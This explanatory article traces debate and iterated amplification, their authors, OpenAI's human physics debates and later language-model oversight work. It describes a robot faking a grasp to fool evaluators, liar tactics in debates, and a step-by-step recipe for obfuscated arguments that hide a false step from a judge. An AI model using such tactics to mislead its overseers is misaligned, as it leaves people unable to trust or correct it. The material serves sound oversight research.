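# The authors of AI safety via debate and iterated amplification, and their later work on overseeing language models

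## The two 2018 proposals and their authors

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human trainers cannot find, or even check, by themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, the model learns to give the same answer unaided, and the cycle repeats. Both are forms of scalable oversight, which aims to keep human supervision reliable when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor.

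Both proposals came from OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in May 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described iterated amplification that October in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

### The limit of learning from human feedback

Christiano and Amodei had already helped to build the method whose limits the two proposals address. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward that a second model has learned from people's comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked which was better, or that they were equally good, or that no comparison was possible.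 A neural network, the reward model, gave every moment of a clip a score, and training adjusted those scores until they predicted the contractor's choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is one half. A lead of two points raises the probability for the higher-scoring clip to about 88%. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the predicted reward, producing new clips to compare. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

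As its main example, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a clumsier backflip.

RLHF works here because anybody can recognise a backflip. The team conceded in the same post that the algorithm does only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks right. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Because somebody could see what had gone wrong, the team had an easy fix, which was to add thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

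Many tasks are too complex for one person to do or to evaluate. Christiano and colleagues give setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network as examples. Outcomes such as several years of growth figures arrive far too slowly to train on. The usual alternative is to train on a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, but an agent that maximises the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

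### Debate

Amplification was the older idea, although its paper came second. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Irving also called debate a version of amplification in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019).

1. Two agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
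3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge might be told to pick the agent that said the most useful true thing. One model can learn to debate by arguing both sides against itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing itself. People don't have time to judge every debate, so another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most debates in their place. After training, the debate is optional, and the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer.

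The proposal rests on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and training that produces strong debaters should also produce honest ones. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question that has to be tested in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All the possible points and counterpoints form a huge tree, but the debate follows only one path down it, which both sides choose because they think it decides the question. An agent that changes its answer, for example to Hawaii, has conceded. Unlike in competitive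 debating among people, an agent can win by finding a flaw in just one of its opponent's points.

How far could such a game reach? Irving and colleagues answer with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they take to solve. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, H. If H answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in the class P, the ones with a quick method of solution. This corresponds to training a model on human answers. If a model proposes solutions and H only checks them, the reach grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify once somebody has found them, as with a completed sudoku. RLHF sits at about this level. Now add an opponent. Alice wins on question q if she has some statement x such that, for every reply y that Bob could make, the judge still sides with her:

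∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Each additional statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula and enlarges the set of problems debate can solve. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs, and they include playing Go perfectly when the number of moves is capped.

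The theorem assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer.

"AI safety via debate" reported one experiment with measured results. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and involved no language or people. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few of an image's bright pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and with four, 48.2%. Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both announced their digits, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. Neither could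 fake a pixel, but the one arguing for the false digit could pick misleading ones. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

| Bright pixels the judge sees | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names its digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The debate columns give the share of games that the honest player won. The scoring favored the liar, which could try all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any one succeeded. Much of the honest player's advantage came from requiring the liar to commit to a digit at the start. Without that rule, the liar could change its claim during the game, and with four pixels the gain over random evidence fell from 37 percentage points to under 12.

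This is decent evidence that a weak judge does better when two opponents choose what it sees. It is not evidence that training makes debaters honest, because the experimenters assigned the honest and lying roles, and a search procedure with full access to the judge chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations. The honest player's advantage also depended partly on which evidence the rules allowed. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player who wanted to prove that a 5 was not an 8 could not point to the dark gap where an 8 would have ink.

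The team also built a website where people could play a similar game about a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, in which each debater could reveal one pixel. After some informal play, they reported that lying was extremely difficult, and they left formal tests for later.

Irving and colleagues devote a long section to how debate could fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a single path through the tree may never reach the premise that would change a judge's mind. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, while debate focuses on one. Training could also cycle. Once both agents become honest, they lose the skill of catching lies because they no longer practice it, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Human debates at OpenAI later revealed another problem, the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument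 for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model being trained X. H and several copies of X form a composite system, Amplify^H(X). To answer a question, H asks a copy of X a useful subquestion, reads the reply, and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer to the original question. X then learns to predict that answer from the question alone. Training a model to give the result of a slow process directly is called distillation.

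Four processes run side by side.

1. H and copies of X answer sample questions, and the system records every decision that H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate those decisions, meaning which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with copies of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

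H′ has to keep learning throughout, because H's decisions depend on the replies, and the replies change as X improves.

At the start X answers at random, so the composite is no better than the person alone. X first learns the simple answers that the person can give without help. The person can then use X to answer questions one step harder, and X learns those answers too. The composite stays slightly more capable than X as X learns to match it. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would produce. Splitting questions into subquestions serves only to generate training data. The finished model answers directly and may well use a quite different method.

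AlphaZero learns by a similar loop, in which a search procedure improves on the network's moves and the network then learns to imitate the search. But the rules of Go determine who wins, while amplification has no external score. The standard for a good answer, including any value judgements, is implicit in how the person divides questions and weighs the replies. To compare two plans for a city's transit system, for example, someone has to decide how much a year of construction noise matters against shorter waits, and the model X is supposed to learn that judgement along with the facts.

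The copies need not work together efficiently, because X can still learn from a composite that does 10% better than a single copy. But the method relies on two strong assumptions, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) names: a person can break any piece of the task into clear smaller components, and a person can do the smallest pieces. To defend a network, for instance, a person would consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, then keep dividing each problem until the questions were as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Critics of task decomposition have mostly challenged the first assumption.

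The experiments tested neither assumption, because a hand-written algorithm took the place of the person. Christiano and colleagues chose five small computational tasks: applying a permutation repeatedly, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over a pattern of inputs, finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and finding which tree in a forest a point belongs to. The permutation task shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose the question is where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated six times. The algorithm asks X where the item lands after three shuffles, then asks where an item in that position lands after three more. It looks up only the result of a single shuffle.

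X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a comparison model that trained on the true answers, at roughly twice the computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used the splitting algorithm between 6,000 times, for the variable assignments, and 24,000 times, for the shortest paths. Learning to divide a problem thus took far less data than learning to solve it from examples. Christiano and colleagues expect this to hold for realistic tasks, though with much larger numbers, but they also say the experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks. They also found that, at each level, the composite makes slightly more mistakes on harder questions than X makes on the easier ones beneath them, because it needs several of X's answers to be right at once.

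Irving and colleagues point out that debate and amplification correspond to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE, debate to the one based on long adversarial games and amplification to the one based on deep recursion. In practice, the methods differ in who comes up with the next question. Amplification relies on a person, or a model imitating one, to think of it, while in debate an opponent looks for whatever would most damage the other side's argument. This helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to pick out the one that matters.

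### One question with 1,024 parts

A company might want to know how many lines in a 1,024-line log file look suspicious. It could split the file in half, then keep splitting each part in half. After ten rounds, each part would be a single line, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

A person who checks everything reads 1,024 lines and does 1,023 additions.

A debate judge does much less, checking ten sums and reading one line. The procedure follows Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers. Alice claims that there are 37 suspicious lines, 20 in the first half and 17 in the second. The judge checks that 20 and 17 make 37. If the true total is 36, at least one of Alice's two counts must be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits her count for that half, the judge checks the sum, Bob names a quarter of the file, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about one line, and the judge reads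 it. If Alice's original total is right and she keeps telling the truth, her claim about the final line will be correct whichever path Bob chooses.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind for yes-or-no questions that break down into "and" and "or" steps. The judge needs to read at most one bit more than the number of levels in this breakdown. With ten levels of two-way splits, the maximum is 11 bits, ten for the branches the debaters took and one for the fact at the end.

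An amplified person sees even less at any one time. When she is asked about the whole file, she asks a copy of the model about each half, receives the answers 20 and 17, and adds them. If the question is about a single line, she reads it. Nobody has to work through the whole tree of questions, because the model first learns to judge single lines, then pairs, then groups of four, and ten doublings later it can answer for the whole file. People still have to make many of these small decisions during training, but the number depends on how many examples the imitating model needs to learn from, and hardly at all on the length of the file.

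Both methods save work by relying on trust. The judge trusts Bob to spot the false half, while the amplified person trusts the copies. The tree contains 2,047 questions, 1,024 about lines and 1,023 about sums. If every answer had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of an error-free tree would be about 13%. A debate judge avoids this buildup of errors as long as Bob can find the mistake.

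### Five components

The checklist below records what the two 2018 proposals contained, so that readers can follow the proposals through their authors' later work. It was compiled for this reference, and neither paper sets out its proposal in this form.

1. Decomposition or adversarial structure. Amplification splits a question into subquestions, and debate sets an opponent to pick the point that matters.
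2. Training by that structure. Debaters learn from winning and losing, and X learns from the composite's answers. Running a debate or a split with a finished model, without training on the result, does not count.
3. Human judgement at the base. A person, or a model that imitates one, gives the verdict in debate and divides and combines in amplification.
4. An argument that honesty wins. Debate has the claim about lies and their refutation. Amplification leans on a relative of it, which Irving and colleagues spell out: lying has to be harder than asking the question that exposes the lie.
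5. Reach beyond what the judge could check alone. The human part stays small while the question grows, as with the log file.

Neither paper showed all five at once. The debate paper's digit experiment did not use a human judge or train the debaters, and the amplification experiments had no human participants.

### The authors

Irving came to OpenAI from Google Brain. According to a short biography of him by LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, he led OpenAI's Reflection Team, then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, and later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, has since introduced him on its podcast as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new group for research on aligning superintelligence. In that interview he recalled an argument with Amodei in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour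 would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expected some kind of break between human-level ability and superintelligence, and doubted that data from before the break would determine what happened after it.

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to AXRP, an AI alignment podcast that interviewed him in December 2021. By then he had moved to the Alignment Research Center. Amodei now heads the AI company Anthropic. Shlegeris had left OpenAI by the time the amplification paper appeared, and later worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, on ways to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

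Beth Barnes wrote neither paper, but much of what follows concerns her. She presented the debate proposal to a seminar at the University of Cambridge on 9 May 2018, the month it came out (Barnes 2018, *AI Safety via Debate*). Irving then hired her at OpenAI, where she had people debate in front of human judges.

| Person | Early work | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Debate (May 2018) | Google DeepMind (there in November 2023); UK AI Security Institute (there in February 2026); Resolution (2026) |
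| Paul Christiano | RLHF (June 2017); debate (May 2018); amplification (October 2018) | Alignment Research Center (there in December 2021); later the US AI Safety Institute |
| Dario Amodei | RLHF (June 2017); debate (May 2018); amplification (October 2018) | Anthropic (chief executive in 2026) |
| Buck Shlegeris | Amplification (October 2018) | Redwood Research (after 2018) |
| Beth Barnes | Cambridge seminar on debate (May 2018) | OpenAI (after May 2018); later METR, which measures AI capabilities |

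## Human debates at OpenAI and the problem they ran into

In 2018 no language model could argue well enough for anyone to try debate in the form that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, who both worked at OpenAI, suggested having people play every role. Two people who know a subject argue for opposing answers, one of them lying, and a third person who doesn't know the subject picks the winner. This is similar to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in research on how people use computers, where a hidden person plays the machine, except that Irving and Askell saw no need to hide anyone.

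Much of the uncertainty about debate concerned people. Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and drops a bias once somebody points it out should reach better answers than she could alone, but one who accepts whatever suits her prejudices should reach worse answers, because debaters will learn to appeal to those prejudices. They guessed that a threshold of ability separates these cases, but did not know which side most people fall on. They also thought a failure would be valuable. Because they expected alignment to get harder as systems grew more capable, a negative result with human debaters would be easier to believe than a positive one.

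They wanted an experiment that would show whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Counting honest wins isn't enough, because many people lie badly for lack of practice. Honest debaters might beat beginners but lose to skilled liars. The task also has to meet some awkward conditions: the experimenters must know the answer but the judge must not, the false answer must be plausible, the judge must have a few facts she can check, and the full proof must be too long to fit in the debate.

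In early trials, small details could easily spoil the result. In the game about a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, a judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest player manages this easily and the liar struggles, but this is poor evidence about AI systems that can lie fluently. In an informal debate at OpenAI about computer science, the liar won even though a layperson sat in on the whole exchange. She had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. For the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the team let the judge ask questions throughout. This time every judge picked the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell published the transcript of this second debate as an illustration, not as real data.

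Human trials of this kind keep the adversarial structure and the human judge from the 2018 proposal, and they directly test the claim that honesty wins. They leave out training, except for what the debaters learn by practising.

### Physics questions and lay judges

Irving and Askell wrote in 2019 that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe the work of a small team in the second half of 2019, which also included Irving and the researcher Long Ouyang. They compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying her according to how good her answers look to a layperson. She would soon learn to give lazy and wrong answers. Rules that kept such a physicist honest might also work for training a model that knows more physics than anyone.

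The team originally planned a conventional experiment in which debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines: their guesses before reading anything, and their answers after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong.

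The team gave this up after finding that the workers rushed. Even smart, motivated judges who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was honest. Barnes and colleagues decided that a small statistical advantage over a baseline would not be worth much. They instead wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and honesty to feel like the stronger position to everyone involved.

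Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melting doesn't change that weight. But a debater can make the bubble sound very important. The team dropped a question about slinkies because none of the debaters could explain why the answer was true, even though videos showed what the answer was.

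The team never published figures on how well the honest debaters did. Neither of its two write-ups gives the number of debates, the share that honest debaters won, or the judges' accuracy against the 90% target. Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for her work, which was closer to having people play the game strategically and changing the rules when it went wrong. In August 2020 she posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, an advertisement for outsiders to play the dishonest debater. She wanted people who were good at physics, skilled at deception and convinced that they could win, and she offered $30 an hour to anyone willing to train as an honest debater. The team published no separate results from that exercise.

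### Finding a trick and changing the rules

The team repeatedly ran debates, looked for a tactic that let the dishonest debater win, stated the problem as precisely as they could, and wrote a rule to stop it. If debates started to work reliably, the team planned to try harder to break them with tougher questions, more people or a bounty.

The earliest problem was that the liar in free-form debates evaded awkward questions by ignoring them or pretending not to understand them. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density, the liar asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question to take back control. The judge lost track of who had answered what. *Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020, lists the main tactics and the rules they wrote in response.

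| What the liar did | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each side makes a few short claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim only |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of a word from one round to the next | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next claim |
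| Claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed | Scores depend on the probabilities that debaters state |

Once the debate narrowed to a single claim in each round, ambiguity became a serious problem. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a liar says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and supports this by claiming that two of them lie between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but the liar has counted 5 twice, because it is also among the primes up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, only 7 is left and the claim is false. The liar can wait to see which part of the argument is attacked and then choose the meaning that protects it. The same thing happened in the physics debates, where "the iceberg" sometimes meant the ice alone and sometimes the ice with its air bubble.

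Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. Asking a dishonest debater what he means doesn't help much if he already knows how the opponent will attack. With AI debaters, the system would save a copy of the model each time it made a statement, and the opponent could later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which answer will be convenient. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If it gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge.

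Barnes told AXRP that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was hopeless because an opponent could ask about anything. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and she suggested questioning a version of the debater that had not seen the later exchanges.

A human debater can't be copied mid-debate, so the team tried to approximate a saved copy. If an answer surprised the opponent, both debaters could return to the round with the unclear statement and continue from there. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer in the debater's place. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems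 whose solutions are exponentially long.

The charge for choosing the next claim also relies on the debaters' knowledge. When two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a lay judge can only guess where to look. The honest debater knows where the real mistake is, so she can pay to steer the debate towards it for several rounds and earn the cost back when the judge sees it. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps paying without finding a mistake to show the judge.

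The scoring rule also needed attention. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar puts it at 99.99%. The liar looks more accurate 98% of the time, so debaters learn to exaggerate if the rule simply rewards the better-looking answer. Under a logarithmic score, he gains about 0.02 points over an honest opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, he loses about 0.09 points per claim by exaggerating.

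### An argument with a flaw that neither debater can find

The loop stopped at a tactic that had already appeared in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the water must go equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster, to make an argument that seemed to show one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly certain this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

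An obfuscated argument is deliberately constructed so that neither debater knows which of its many steps is wrong, even though both know that its conclusion is false.

Suppose that an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. If the honest debater knew which one, she could lead the judge to it in seven rounds by naming the half that contained it each time, as in the example of the log file. Without that knowledge she can only guess, and her chance of finding the error is about 1%, whether she guesses a half each round or picks a single step at random. She can truthfully say only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. The dishonest debater can reply that if there were a mistake, she would have pointed to it.

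The judge might respond by rejecting any long argument that the other side says contains an error. But a liar can say the same about a sound argument with 100 steps. The two debates look almost identical to the judge, because in both, one debater defends a long argument while the other says there is a mistake somewhere but cannot point to it. Every step of the sound argument is correct, as are 99 of the 100 steps in the flawed one, so checking a step will rarely tell the judge which is which. The table assumes that the judge initially considers the argument equally likely to be sound or to have one false step.

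| Steps the judge checks | Chance of finding the false step, if there is one | Judge's confidence that the argument is sound, if she finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 90.9% |

If the judge accepts long arguments unless somebody shows her the mistake, the liar nearly always wins. If she rejects them unless she has checked almost every step, she throws out true conclusions along with false ones, and the debate saves her hardly any work. She also can't check almost every step of a million-step argument, and debate was meant to let her judge arguments that long.

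Barnes and Christiano give a method for building these arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true. He asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which. He can split each assertion again in the same way, using a new statement with a 50% chance of being true. After seven rounds of splitting, he has 128 claims, of which one is false.

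In ordinary language the recipe is looser. The liar looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest expert would say, and that is probably true if his answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He then defends that subclaim the same way, and repeats the process until he is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove whatever he likes. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

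The honest debater can sometimes avoid the problem by giving a shorter argument, but experts often know things for reasons they cannot lay out in steps a layperson would follow. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems recognises which approach will work, but she may need a very long argument to justify that instinct from simple principles. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, one had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished, and the other had more than 20 after a single branch. For many of the smallest claims, the judge would have had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

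AI models have the same difficulty, possibly in a worse form. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to show how well the rule worked on one half of the training data, then on half of that half, and so on, but it would not have retained those details.

The 2018 result about PSPACE avoided this problem because its idealised debaters could always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have realistic limits, a judge can essentially trust only arguments that the debaters have the resources to check. These can still be much longer than anything a person could check alone, but they can't be the exponentially long arguments the team had hoped for.

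### How far the problem reaches

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Barnes had found and fixed flaws in quick succession until she reached this one, where the work stalled. He said that the problem had appeared in experiments before it did in theory, and that there is still no good solution, although he and others have since designed debate protocols aimed at it.

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 write-up, however, credits Irving and others with pointing out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computation than the debaters have. The human debates added the more specific observation that a person arguing in plain English could often create such a situation on purpose, and that the result looked much like honest argument. The evidence was informal. Barnes told AXRP that the team had made up a number of obfuscated arguments and judged them by eye, and that they had not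 established the point firmly enough to compel others to believe it.

The problem also affects iterated amplification. There is no liar in that method, but a person can split a question into subquestions that look reasonable and that the model cannot answer. Barnes explained in reply to a reader that nobody can always tell such a split from a good one without unpacking the entire tree of questions. Irving extends the point to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles. A model may be better at producing evidence for a claim than evidence against it. If the decisive evidence is against the claim, any method that relies on the model to explain itself can reward the wrong answer.

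Irving said that scalable oversight methods have "a pretty good shot" at running into this problem if developers push them to superintelligence, though "not with certainty". But it could be rare in ordinary use. The physics questions were a small and unusual sample, which the team chose partly because they confused judges and had no simple, decisive argument for the right answer. One reader asked whether the finding was peculiar to physics, and whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Barnes answered that they had not done so systematically.

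Many real arguments also don't need every step to be correct. If a false conclusion needs 30 bad steps out of 100, a judge who checks ten at random has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano accept that debate can handle arguments this robust, but they doubt that many important decisions depend on such arguments.

An expert may also notice that an obfuscated argument looks odd. Barnes said that in mechanics she might find it fishy that someone had avoided the simpler approach through energy. This helps only if the expert can explain her suspicion to the judge, and in quantum physics Barnes would have had no idea what a normal argument looked like. Human trials could also understate the danger, since Barnes thought people might not be naturally good at a strategy that a trained model could master. Whether the problem is rare or common therefore remains untested.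 The experiments do show that the 2018 argument for honesty has a gap that better debate rules had not closed.

Barnes and Christiano decided that further human debates were not the best way to study the problem, and that theory or experiments with models would be more useful. They began looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without defending each conclusion in a debate. By the time AXRP published its interview in April 2021, Barnes was no longer working on debate, and Christiano was setting up his own research organisation.

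## Splitting tasks into parts at OpenAI and Ought

In 2019, while Barnes's team staged debates between people, some colleagues at OpenAI were preparing language models to take part. Debate and amplification both need a model that can exchange questions and answers with a person in ordinary language. Until then, researchers had mostly used RLHF to train simulated robots and game-playing agents.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Irving, Christiano and Amodei, applied learning from human preferences to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their practical reason was that imitating example texts doesn't correct the mistakes a model makes once it writes for itself. Their safety reason was that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling would all need models that learn from human judgements about language. In recursive reward modelling, a third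 proposal from 2018, people train assistants that then help them evaluate a more capable model. The team doubted that language models were ready for any of the three proposals in full and called their own work a step in that direction.

The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For each text, it wrote four continuations, and a paid labeller picked the best. GPT-2 was then trained on these choices with RLHF, with a penalty for straying too far from what it would have written before this training. Without the penalty, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

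5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness.

The method worked less well for summaries, even with 60,000 labels. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were mainly checking for copied text because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 for Reddit and 29 for news were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model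 trained on human-written summaries.

These texts were at most 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A labeller could read one in a couple of minutes, yet the training still rewarded the wrong quality. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of rating it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both are present.

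### Summarising a book one passage at a time

OpenAI's labellers needed over 12 hours on average to read a novel and more than an hour to summarise it, which made summaries of novels slow to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise whole novels without asking its trainers to read them. Christiano managed the team with Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 RLHF paper. Ouyang had worked on the physics debates.

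Their GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so they couldn't read a whole novel at once either. The team used a fixed algorithm to cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until only one summary was left. The summaries of a typical book formed the tree below, where the third row's count is calculated from the others.

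| Level | Tasks per book | What the summariser reads | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| First combination | about 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Second combination | at least 3 | up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | the summaries that remain | 384 tokens |

A 120,000-token book thus shrinks to about 1/300 of its length. At every level, the model also received the most recent summaries from earlier in the book, to provide some information about who the characters were.

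People gave feedback on one box of the tree at a time:

1. The best available model filled in the summaries below that box.
2. A labeller read what the box contained, either a passage or a string of lower summaries.
3. The labeller wrote a summary of it, or compared two that the model had written.
4. The model learned to imitate the written summaries, and later trained by RLHF on the comparisons.

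Labellers looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and higher up the tree they also wanted larger themes instead of lists of events. They judged how good each summary was for its length, so that the model couldn't do better just by writing more. They compared each summary only with the text it summarized, so a labeller near the top of the tree never checked whether the summaries she was reading were true to the book.

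This made feedback quicker to collect. A labeller spent about two and a half minutes reading a passage and a minute and a half on each comparison. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting summaries of whole books would have taken over 50 times as long per example, so the time spent on about 100,000 labels would have covered at most 2,000 books.

The team first trained on the opening passages of books, then added the first combination step, and later the whole tree. A model trained only up to the first combination step summarised whole books about as well as one trained at every level. Combining summaries near the top of the tree apparently takes much the same skill as combining them near the bottom, which a recursive method needs.

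The team tested the models on 40 books that GPT-3 could not have seen, the most popular of 2020 on the website Goodreads. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also scored 5 or 6, but the model's average score was far below the human average.

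The summaries often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, from a model trained only to imitate labellers, mentions that he "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, but never explains who she is. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes at each level carry over to the one above. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book when the summaries in front of them looked contradictory, but decided against it because the models had too little room for the extra text and the task would have become harder to run.

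Other failures came from splitting the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A mystery novel may mention a detail in chapter 2 that turns out to matter in chapter 30, after the summary of chapter 2 has left it out. Love or resentment may build up through dozens of small remarks, none important enough to be included in the first round of summaries.

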